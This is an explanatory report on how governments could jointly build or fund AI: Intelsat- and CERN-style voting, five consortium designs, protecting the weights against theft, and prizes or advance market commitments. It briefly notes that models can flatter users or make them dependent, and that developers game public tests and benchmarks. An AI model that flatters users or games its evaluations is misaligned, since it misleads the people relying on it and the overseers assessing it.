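Governments that worry about losing access to a foreign model can build one together. No single supplier could then switch it off, and the members could decide what it should be good at and how thoroughly to test it. They would have to settle six questions first:

- Who pays?
- Who votes, and how much does each vote count?
- Where do the computers stand?
- Who owns the finished model?
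- Who may use it?
- What happens when a member leaves?

Decisions about funding, voting and where to put the computers affect one another. A country that pays half the bill will want more than one vote in twenty, and a country that hosts all the computers can seize them whatever the voting rules are. Intelsat, a satellite consortium that began in 1964, and CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, settled these questions very differently. Several proposals for developing AI jointly borrow from one or the other.

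### Intelsat's first voting rules

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it could have built a worldwide system alone. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that it chose partners because the US government wanted a quick success in space and influence in developing countries, and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. European governments considered building a rival system but lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

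The founders signed a temporary agreement in August 1964 and expected to spend $200 million. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each of the 19 founders a quota that set its share of the costs, votes and ownership.

| Founder | Quota | Share of $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | $122 million |
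| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France, West Germany | 6.1% each | $12.2 million each |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Italy | 2.2% | $4.4 million |
| Japan, Switzerland | 2% each | $4 million each |
| Ten other European states | 5.7% together | $11.4 million together |

A committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone, provided that members with another 8.5 points attended the meeting. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points, or 73.5 in all. If every founder was represented, the quotas had these effects:

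- The United States could block any important decision, because all the others together had only 39 points.
- Britain and France could supply the extra 12.5 points between them, since they had 14.5.
- Opponents of an American proposal needed more than 26.5 points to stop it. Britain, France and West Germany had only 20.6, but the European founders together had 30.5.
- If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including satellites, budgets and launches, the extra margin fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5, so with their help the United States could overrule a united Europe. Britain's 8.4 points would not have been enough.

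Newcomers could together receive at most 17% of the quotas, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion to make room. The American quota could therefore fall to about 50.6%, which was still a majority.

Intelsat's members jointly owned the satellites and their control equipment, while each country arranged its own ground stations. COMSAT, the American company that cast the US votes, also managed the system. Members paid no royalties on the project's inventions when they used them for the shared system. A member could leave on three months' notice, but it had to pay what it owed and a sum towards contracts that Intelsat had already signed. The remaining members then took over its quota.

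### How the United States gave up control

The Europeans accepted American control because the agreement promised a new negotiation within a few years. That negotiation produced INTELSAT's permanent agreement (1971), which took effect in 1973. Each member's investment now depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. The other governors split any excess equally, which helped the smallest most. If the United States had been entitled to 50% on a board of 20, each of the other 19 governors would have gained about half a percentage point.

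A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. The United States had 40% of the votes, so to reach two-thirds it needed at least three other governors with another 26.7% between them. The others had only 60%, so they could not reach two-thirds without the United States. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could pass a decision against the opposition of the United States and two allies, so the United States needed three allies to be sure of a veto. Four other governors with more than a third of the votes could block a decision that the United States wanted.

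COMSAT also lost the management of the system, in a transition that ended in 1979. Even so, the United States got most of what it wanted. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the signing, and covered all continents by 1969. The United States had also used its early control to choose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These needed simpler ground stations than AT&T's design and could serve poorer countries as well as the busy routes across the Atlantic. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then it faced competition from cables and regional satellites, and the Cold War no longer gave the United States a reason to support it.

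A similar bargain would be riskier in AI. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead to shrink, which made the later negotiation worth waiting for. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage may grow. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Its partners would do better to insist on the protections they need in the first agreement.

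### CERN's equal votes

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives every member one vote but bases contributions on national income. According to CERN's scale of contributions, the 25 members are due to pay 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) in 2026, including 252 million from Germany and about 2 million from Estonia.

Approving the budget takes a two-thirds majority of the members voting, which is 17 if all 25 vote. The 17 smallest contributors pay less than 23% of the total and could in principle outvote the eight that pay the rest. The nine smallest pay less than 6% and could block a budget that the other 16 supported.

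Germany can accept CERN's voting rules because it has little to lose in a vote. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results available to everyone, so members have no secret product to divide. A large contributor can also leave at the end of the financial year after it gives notice, which gives smaller contributors a reason to consider its views.

A frontier model would have great commercial and military value, so its owners might want to keep the weights secret. Governments that paid for most of the model would be unlikely to let the smallest contributors decide whether to release the weights. CERN's rules better suit a laboratory that publishes its work.

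### Five designs for AI

Most of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can. Five designs cover the main possibilities.

In 2024, Daan Juijn and colleagues at the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed a "CERN for AI", a public research laboratory meant to give the EU a role in developing advanced AI. The think tank later estimated that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, so each year would cost about eight times CERN's annual budget.

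In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on its development by everyone else.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", an international project that would start with the United States and eight allies. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Member countries would stop frontier training outside the project.

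Middle powers could also set up a multinational company with public backing, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI" that US allies could threaten to build if Washington refused to share control.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies continue to develop AGI but open their ownership to investors worldwide. Foreign governments, pension funds and individuals would buy shares in the leading laboratories, which the host government would regulate.

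The table applies the six questions to each design. Its first and fourth columns carry over the rules of CERN and Airbus.

| | CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Airbus-style company | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, by national income | Member states | Members, in proportion to their shares | Partner companies, with government loans | Private and public investors |
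| Who votes | Each state equally | Member states | States, by shareholding; the US has 52% | Partner companies, by shareholding | Shareholders, with more votes for some shares than for others |
| Where the computers stand | At the laboratory's sites | At highly secure sites | Half in the US, half in other founding states | Spread among the partners' countries | Mostly in the host country, some abroad |
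| Who owns the model | The laboratory | The consortium | The project, with parts of the weights in each founding state | The company | The company |
| Who may use it | Everyone, if the laboratory publishes it | Signatories share the benefits | Members, and on restricted terms other states that stop frontier training | Paying customers | Paying customers, if the host government allows it |
| What happens when a member leaves | It stops paying after notice | It could develop AI alone again unless the others prevent it | The others can shut down its data centres and withhold their parts of the weights | Its companies can stay as suppliers | It sells its shares |

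#### Votes in an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill would give 52% of the shares to the United States and a combined 15% to the eight other founders: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which have agreed to stop training frontier models, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Taiwan is not a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later.

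The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Decisions about the model's basic goals, its deployment and the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block them. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass such a decision over the objections of all the other holders.

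The plan would let companies buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were excluded from the vote count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then reach the two-thirds threshold alone, and only the rule about six founders would restrain it. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the American share of votes. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them so that others can criticise them.

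#### Votes in a company

Bostrom's design needs no treaty and is close to the current system, since anyone can already buy shares in Google's parent company or Meta. Foreign investors would share the profits, so rival states would have less reason to race or sabotage the leader. A single country might hold up to 20% of the shares.

But shares give their holders income more reliably than influence. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, that some shares could carry 1,000 votes and others one. If 1% of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each, their holders would have 91% of the votes. A foreign fund whose ordinary shares made up 20% of the company would have 1.8%. Bostrom would offer shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. This would give countries a reason to accept the framework, but the company's founders might not want to give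 up voting power.

Shareholders would also remain subject to the host government. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, a Canadian shareholder would have lost access like any other Canadian. Bostrom proposes treaties against expropriation, data centres in several countries and computers that stop working unless enough countries regularly send a coded approval. The US government would have to accept these limits on its own power, and its consent is as hard to obtain as a vote in a joint project.

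Bostrom argues that his design would still spread ownership more widely than an American state project. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts worldwide share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. However, he compares his design only with a single-country project, and a consortium of many countries could score lower than either.

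### What middle powers could pool

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for a project without the United States or China. The 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. According to the Paris Peace Forum, where Abecassis works, their main finding is that middle powers could feasibly build competitive frontier models by pooling computers, talent and data. In an announcement by the South Korean university KAIST, Bengio warns that middle powers working alone will probably soon face "insurmountable barriers to independent frontier AI development".

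The available compute gives this argument some support. Chinese laboratories are only months behind the frontier with 10% to 15% of the world's compute. Countries other than the United States and China together have about 10% according to the Paris Peace Forum and about 18% according to Epoch AI. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's website, says that these countries also have a majority of the world's top researchers. But their chips are spread over many owners, including American cloud companies, and most of the chips are already in use for other work. The countries would also have to persuade researchers to turn down offers from the leading laboratories.

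Airbus is an encouraging precedent for countries that want to build models jointly, if they are patient. It began in 1970 as a French and German consortium, and governments lent it money to develop new aircraft. The British government had pulled out the year before, but the manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed and built the wings, and Britain's national aircraft company became a partner in 1979. Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003, 33 years after it began. A joint AI project would not have that long, but it could learn more from its competitors than Airbus could from Boeing, because some AI research and model weights are published.

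### What governments are financing

So far governments have put far more money into computers than into jointly built models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private investment. It includes €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In November 2025 the Commission started a €107 million research pilot called RAISE. RAISE comes closest to the "CERN for AI" that the Commission's president had promised, but its main purpose is to help scientists use AI.

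The joint models built so far have had small budgets. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers from many countries built BLOOM, an open-weight model for 46 languages, on a French public supercomputer. France contributed computer time worth about €3 million. OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, brings together 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for European languages.

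Switzerland's Apertus is a national project, but it is a good test of what public money can buy. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, with the weights, the training code and instructions for rebuilding the training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. This took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, according to the formula for training compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, which is about sixteen times as much. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 from the spring of 2024. A hospital can inspect Apertus and run it without anyone's permission, but the model is well behind the frontier.

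| Project | Budget | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37 million | Time on European public supercomputers |
| Apertus | 20 million francs over four years for the research programme behind it, plus computer time | 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the larger model |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Access to European public supercomputers |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion | Up to 500,000 chips |
| Stargate, data centres for OpenAI | $500 billion | 10 gigawatts, or about 7 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each |

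The two largest budgets are planned investments over several years, not annual spending. The think tank CEPA cites Stargate's $500 billion as the American answer to Europe's announcements, and doubts that more computers alone will produce successful European developers. Europe has expensive electricity and imports its best chips, and its researchers may have to divide their work among several sites. CEPA also thinks European developers need customers, especially governments.

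Middle powers have started to combine companies as well. Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance in early 2026, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere announced it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift Over AI*). In June the EU agreed to work more closely on AI with South Korea and signed a digital partnership with Brazil. None of these arrangements gives several governments a vote on how to train a model. The Cohere purchase comes closest to an Airbus for AI, but shareholders control the combined company.

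### Cost and speed

A joint project could probably afford a large training run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, one gigafactory would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The experiments that show researchers what to train are a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on work other than the final training of released models. CERN's members pay less than a third of that each year for their whole laboratory. A project with enough chips for one big run but few for experiments would have to rely on methods developed by others.

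Bostrom doubts that an international body could match a company's speed. Even the quickest precedents took years. Intelsat's temporary agreement came two years after the US law that started the process, and CERN's convention took effect more than two and a half years after governments agreed to plan the laboratory. AI has advanced several generations in that much time.

Intelsat saved time by buying what it needed. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed, and private companies built it. An AI project could similarly hire an existing developer, or it could adapt an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. AI Singapore, a government programme, adapted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model for South-East Asian languages in 2025. The result costs little and nobody can switch it off. But Alibaba had already decided what went into the training data, and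 the programme will depend on others for the next strong base model.

### Theft of the weights

Giving more countries access to a model gives thieves more places to try to steal it. Bostrom points out that an international laboratory would employ people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and would have to stop them from stealing code or weights. CERN does not have this problem because it publishes its results.

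MacAskill proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder one part, so that at least six of the nine have to cooperate to unlock them. If each founder instead held a complete copy, a thief with an independent 20% chance of breaking into each founder's storage would have an 87% chance of getting the model. Needing six parts would cut that to 0.3%. The same rule would stop the United States from taking the model for itself, but any four founders could make the model unusable by withholding their parts.

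Splitting the weights protects only the stored copy. Chips need the weights in usable form to train or run the model, and the people who manage those chips may be able to copy them. Half of the computers in MacAskill's plan would be in the United States, so the protection would depend on secure hardware that the other founders had examined. MacAskill proposes the arrangement only if it is technically feasible.

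### One more racer or a single developer

A new project near the frontier could make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, adding a fourth laboratory raised the chance of catastrophe. Middle powers that built a strong model to gain independence would add to a danger that they also face. A project a year or more behind would put less pressure on the leaders but give its members less protection against losing access.

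MAGIC avoids adding another competitor to the race by shutting down the other projects. Its members would need to stop every capable company and persuade every capable state, including China, which makes it the hardest of the five to set up. Bostrom considers it a remote possibility that the United States and China would both give up their own efforts for a joint one. An Intelsat for AGI would require less of China at first, but Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

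If such a monopoly came about, its owners would have extraordinary power. Nine governments would find that power harder to abuse than one would, because each would fear the others and could use its veto or shut down the computers. But users would have no other supplier, and governments that agreed to use the model against their critics or against non-members could outvote those that objected. The members could limit these risks by letting outside evaluators publish their findings and by requiring a new vote every few years to keep the monopoly. MacAskill tentatively prefers a joint project to the alternatives he thinks feasible, but considers concentration of power one of the main reasons for doubt.

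### Projects limited to safety or public needs

Governments could avoid many of these problems by building a joint safety laboratory instead of a frontier model. The laboratory would produce methods that every developer could use, and one good laboratory is enough for that kind of work. It could publish most of its results, so CERN's system of equal votes would suit it. It would still need access to frontier models, which the leading developers would have to grant. Safer methods may also encourage companies to move faster.

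Such cooperation exists on a small scale. In July 2025 Britain's AISI started the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. By comparison, CERN's members pay more than 50 times that amount each year.

Countries could also jointly build models for particular public needs. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan advise middle powers to choose problems for which good data and technology already exist. They also recommend that each country gain more from cooperating than it gives up, and that voters be able to see the benefit.

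Weather forecasting meets all of these conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments have jointly funded since the 1970s, began running its own AI forecasting model alongside its traditional one in February 2025. Members pay according to national income, the main computers are in Bologna, and the centre publishes the model's weights. A country that left would lose its influence over the next version but could keep using the current one.

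## Paying for systems that benefit society

Governments can also get a model for a public need without building it themselves, by describing the result they want and paying any developer that delivers it. Supporters hope this approach could unite parties who would never sign the same list of prohibitions.

### Agreeing on results instead of prohibitions

The United States, China and Kenya would argue for years about a cap on training compute, but all three have patients who need better medicines, hospitals that hackers can attack, and people who would learn more easily in their first language. If they jointly paid for systems that meet these needs, each would get a result it could show its voters, and developers would have a reason to take part voluntarily. A prohibition requires each party to give something up, and each benefits only if the others give it up too.

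Rival countries have paid for a shared benefit before. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine to the campaign against smallpox, and the United States contributed money and experts. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. However, contributing to the campaign did not stop the Soviet Union from producing smallpox as a weapon in the same period, as Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, later disclosed.

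The argument holds only if the parties want a result enough to pay for it and can agree on a test of whether they have received it. Buying the result must also not spread the danger they disagree about, and in AI it often does. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers, and a model that designs medicines may be able to design poisons. Payment can therefore supplement rules but not replace them. The fourth guardrail of the proposed Manchester Compact likewise pairs beneficial uses with keeping AI away from bad actors.

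### Positive alignment and the question of who decides

A more ambitious version of the idea would change what developers aim for in every model. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and most of it aims to prevent harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for a second research programme on systems that actively support human and ecological flourishing while remaining safe. Its co-authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

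Laukkonen and colleagues compare training models towards good aims to a change in psychology, which concentrated on illness for most of the twentieth century and later began to study what makes lives go well. A model can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. Developers now correct such faults one at a time, often after they have caused harm. Laukkonen and colleagues think a model trained towards good aims might avoid many of these faults from the start. This is a hypothesis, supported mainly by the analogy with psychology.

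Under one proposed measure, a tutoring system would succeed if it helped a pupil finish a task and also taught the pupil to do the next one alone. A company that earns money from time spent with its chatbot has little reason to aim for this, but a school system could pay for it.

The proposal's proponents take seriously the objection that it is paternalistic, since someone has to decide what a better life is if a model steers people towards one. They list four families of theories, which define well-being as happiness, getting what one wants, having certain goods such as friendship, or developing virtues, but they don't choose between them. They argue that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, and contrast their approach with China's legal requirement that AI services follow "core socialist values".

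Under this alternative, developers would supply adaptable base models, and communities would add their own values on top. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Public assemblies could help write the principles for the base model. In an early experiment, about 1,000 people drafted principles that Anthropic used to train a model. That model was less biased than a comparison model and did equally well on standard tests.

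This leaves the question of who speaks for a community, since a government might claim to represent a minority whose language it suppresses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues more broadly that alignment researchers often try to align models with "human values" without defining the term, and seldom consult the disciplines that study values.

Laukkonen and colleagues also concede that people agree more easily on what counts as harm than on what counts as flourishing. Parties who disagree about prohibitions can still hope to unite around results they want if they buy specific things. China and France do not need to agree on what a good life is to both want a tuberculosis drug. An international fund therefore has a better chance with a narrow list of results than with a general promise of beneficial AI. It should let the people who will use a product help write its test.

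### Five ways to pay

Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for work in advance, from pull funding, which pays for a verified result. According to the Center for Global Development, a think tank, pull funding works well when funders know what they need but not who can best provide it. In the table, grants are push funding, prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding, and procurement can be either.

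| Tool | What the funder pays, and when | Proof it requires | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | A fixed sum after success | The best score, or the first pass of a test | Train on the test, or enter a version it never releases |
| Advance market commitment | A top-up on each sale once the product passes a test | A pass, then records of use | Lobby for a test it can already pass, or invent users |
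| Public procurement | The contract price, in stages or on delivery | Acceptance tests by the agency that ordered the system | Bid low, then raise the price when the agency can't easily switch |
| Grant of compute or data | Computer time or data before the work starts | A convincing proposal, then progress reports | Request help for work it would have done anyway |
| Liability or insurance terms | Lower damages or premiums while the system is in use | An audit, then the record of claims | Produce good paperwork without changing the model, or hide incidents |

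#### Prizes

A well-designed prize can get results quickly. The US defence research agency DARPA finished its two-year AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million.

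The organisers used new flaws, so the teams could not look up the answers. Public tests are easier to game. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking and released a different version for download. A winning entry may also be of little use even if nobody games the test. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a better way to recommend films but never adopted the complete winning system, because the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

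#### Procurement

Public procurement avoids Netflix's problem when the agency that sets the test will also use the product. Britain launched its first competitions under a £100 million scheme in 2026 to shorten hospital waiting lists and strengthen cybersecurity, among other aims, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Sovereign AI, the government unit running the scheme, says an early public customer can help a company prove its technology and find other buyers.

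A government that buys AI at a low initial price may have to pay more later. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1. Once thousands of officials rely on a system, replacing it is expensive, so the supplier can charge more. Agencies can protect themselves by keeping their data in a format other systems can read and agreeing on later prices at the start.

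#### Grants of compute and data

Pull funding is of little use to universities that cannot fund the work themselves until the money arrives. Grants of compute let them start, and grants of data can help even more with languages that have few written texts. The funder bears the loss if the work fails, but can limit it by releasing the compute in stages as the university meets targets.

#### Liability and insurance

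Making developers liable for the harm they cause rewards safer design without a fund. Suppose a medical model has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a safer design would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 2%. A developer that has to pay for all the harm would pay $3 million less in damages on average, so it chooses the safer design. A small company that could pay at most $40 million before going bankrupt would save only $1.2 million, less than the safer design costs, so it keeps the riskier one. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 million would restore the incentive, as long as the premium reflected the safer design's lower risk.

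A developer that nobody can hold liable has no financial reason to pay for safeguards. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which asked governments to regulate facial recognition because a company that adds safeguards against misuse may never recover their cost. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, making it easier for people injured by defective AI to claim damages.

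Insurers still have few past AI claims on which to base their prices. In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A reader of Pathways AI argues that cheaper cover for companies that meet certain standards could make many uses of AI safer at once. That is plausible for common failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, but much less so for a catastrophe, which no insurer could pay for and for which there are no past claims to learn from.

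### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. WHO estimated in 2007 that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, but it was expensive and did not cover some strains common in poor countries.

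Six donors pledged $1.5 billion: Italy $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. Gavi, an alliance that helps lower-income countries buy vaccines, explains the rules in *How it works*.

- An independent committee checked whether each vaccine met a published description of what poor countries needed.
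- A manufacturer promised to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose.
- In return it received the same proportion of the fund, paid as an extra $3.50 on about the first fifth of its doses.

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. The designers linked the money to promised supply because, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) show in *Advance Market Commitments*, with a simple subsidy per dose a single supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund over time.

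The pledge also solves what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has spent the money to develop a vaccine, buyers can press it to sell at little more than the cost of production. A company that expects this may never start development. A binding pledge made before the company invests removes that risk.

By the end of 2019, more than 215 million children in 60 countries had received the pneumococcal vaccine, according to Gavi. Coverage in the countries Gavi supports had risen to 49%, just above the world average of 48%. The price fell to $2.90 a dose, and in 2020 the Serum Institute of India joined as a supplier at $2.00. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

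It is less clear how much of this would have happened anyway. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But the two vaccines differ in other ways, and the three economists had helped design the commitment. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* recommended further checks on the estimates.

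Gavi's final evaluation found that the commitment increased supply but found no evidence that it sped up research on the vaccines already in development. It also found weak price competition and serious shortages in the first years.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, is the main critic of the advance market commitment. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) calculates that Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money for vaccines they were already developing. MSF also objects that the donors did not know what the vaccines cost to make, and that the agreement did not require the companies to share their technology with manufacturers in poorer countries. Middle-income countries outside the scheme paid about $80 a child, according to MSF's figures in Healio's *MSF* (2019), and many did not introduce the vaccine.

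Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have taken part for less, but argue that offering too little is the worse mistake, because children die if the companies refuse. They calculate that $3.50 was a better price than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk of refusal, though the 4% figure depends heavily on what else the savings could have bought.

The vaccine may also cost more than the $83 they cite for each year of healthy life saved. Chen et al. (2024), in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness*, used newer evidence from poorer countries and estimated 851 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for local prices. Pneumococcal disease still kills about 211,000 children under five a year, according to Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026).

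The vaccine pledge is good evidence that a pledge can get an almost finished product to many more people, but weak evidence that it can produce an invention. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find that the best design depends on how close the product is to being finished. An AI health assistant in a neglected language is nearly finished, because developers can adapt existing models. A general-purpose model that never invents facts is much further off, and nobody knows which method would achieve it.

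### A worked example for AI

Suppose several governments want a health assistant that nurses can use in 20 languages that commercial products serve badly. In this example, which uses invented figures, the system costs $80 million to develop, and the governments expect 30 million uses at $1 each. Without help, a developer would receive $30 million in revenue and lose $50 million before running costs, so nobody would build it.

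If the governments add $2 to each use, the developer earns 30 million × $3 = $90 million, which is $10 million more than it spent. This is enough if success is certain. If the assistant has only a 70% chance of passing the test, the developer breaks even when:

0.7 × 30 × (1 + s) = 80

Here s is the top-up in dollars, and the other amounts are in millions. The top-up is about $2.81 per use, so the governments have to pledge about $84 million.

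If funders pledge to pay $84 million only if the product succeeds, and its chance of success is 70%, they will spend $59 million on average. An advance grant of $59 million would have the same average cost, and the developer would break even either way. But the pledge is better at discouraging weak applicants. A developer that privately puts its chance of success at 40% would expect to lose about $34 million under the pledge and only $9 million with the grant.

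However, the pledge requires a developer that can find $80 million and wait to be paid. That favours large companies, as the vaccine commitment did. The governments could combine a smaller pledge with a grant for early work. The Serum Institute, which eventually offered the cheapest pneumococcal vaccine, received substantial grants as well as the promise of a market.

Payment per use is also more vulnerable to fraud for software than for vaccines. A dishonest developer could have a program pose as nurses, pay itself the $1 price for each fake use, and collect $2.81 from the governments each time. To guard against this, the governments could pay only for uses that a registered clinic confirms, and call a random sample of patients to check.

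They would also have to decide who bears the risk that demand is low. If the assistant passed the test but was used 20 million times instead of 30 million, the developer would earn only $76 million. A guaranteed minimum payment would solve this, but it would reduce the developer's incentive to make something that nurses want to use.

### Sharing one pledge between states

Suppose five states would each gain $30 million from a working assistant. None would pledge $84 million alone, but if they split it, each would pledge about $17 million and come out $13 million ahead if the assistant worked. If one state stayed out, the other four would still gain by paying $21 million each. The fifth would get the same benefit without paying, so every state has a reason to wait for the others.

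A common remedy is to make pledges binding only when they total $84 million. This protects states from paying into a fund that never becomes large enough, but they are still tempted to wait for others to pay. The members could also reserve a benefit, such as language coverage, for states that pay. A state that joins before the test is final would have its languages included, while one that joins later could use the assistant only in the languages that others have paid for.

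Contributions do not have to be equal. Italy gave almost 13 times as much as Norway to the vaccine fund, and no formula determined the amounts. The donors paid the World Bank, which held the money and passed it on under the agreed terms, so manufacturers did not have to collect from six donors separately. An AI fund would need a similar intermediary, because a developer might work for three years and then face a new government that did not care about its predecessor's promise to pay.

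The five states would need one shared test. Each could supply hidden cases in its own languages and have local nurses grade the answers. The assistant should have to pass in every language, because a developer could reach a good average by doing well in only the ten easiest. The test could also require evidence of careful development, so that the pledge provides the kind of reward for care that race models support.

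The members might want the finished model's weights to be public, so that clinics could run it without depending on the developer. But anyone could then offer the assistant for free, and the developer would lose its $30 million in sales. To cover this loss, the pledge would have to rise from $84 million to about $114 million, or another $6 million from each of the five states. That may be a fair price, given that America's allies lost access to Anthropic's best models for 18 days.

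The hardest question is who may compete. The pledge would be most effective if Alibaba, Mistral and a Kenyan start-up could all win the money, but the US Congress is unlikely to finance a fund that could pay Alibaba. The members could limit payment to open models whose safety any member can test, wherever the developer is based, but states that mainly want to support their own industry would refuse.

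### What funders have paid for so far

Britain has made one of the first advance commitments in AI. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million (about $200 million), part of a £1.1 billion plan, to buy new kinds of chips from start-ups and British firms. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* describes a £100 million government promise, modelled on Britain's purchase of COVID vaccines, to buy chips that meet set performance standards. Liz Kendall, as science secretary, admitted that the amount "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending.

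The scheme in the *UK AI Hardware Plan* is national, and it supports an industry more than it changes how anyone designs models. The plan dates from the Starmer government, which has since left office, so start-ups do not yet know how well its promise will survive the change of prime minister.

Most international funding has come as grants. Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI, started at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies. In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years. From 2018 to 2023, US foundations gave a little more than $300 million to AI programmes, about a third of it for governance, according to *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024). Harris and Deb argue that foundations should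 pay for the first version of an international AI institution because they can take risks and act before governments have agreed.

The table compares these sums with commercial spending.

| Scheme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £15 million | Research on keeping AI under control |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million in prizes | Systems that find and repair software flaws |
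| British procurement scheme | Up to £100 million | AI for health, security and public services |
| British chip commitment | £150 million | New AI chips |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch | Data, open tools and other public-interest AI |
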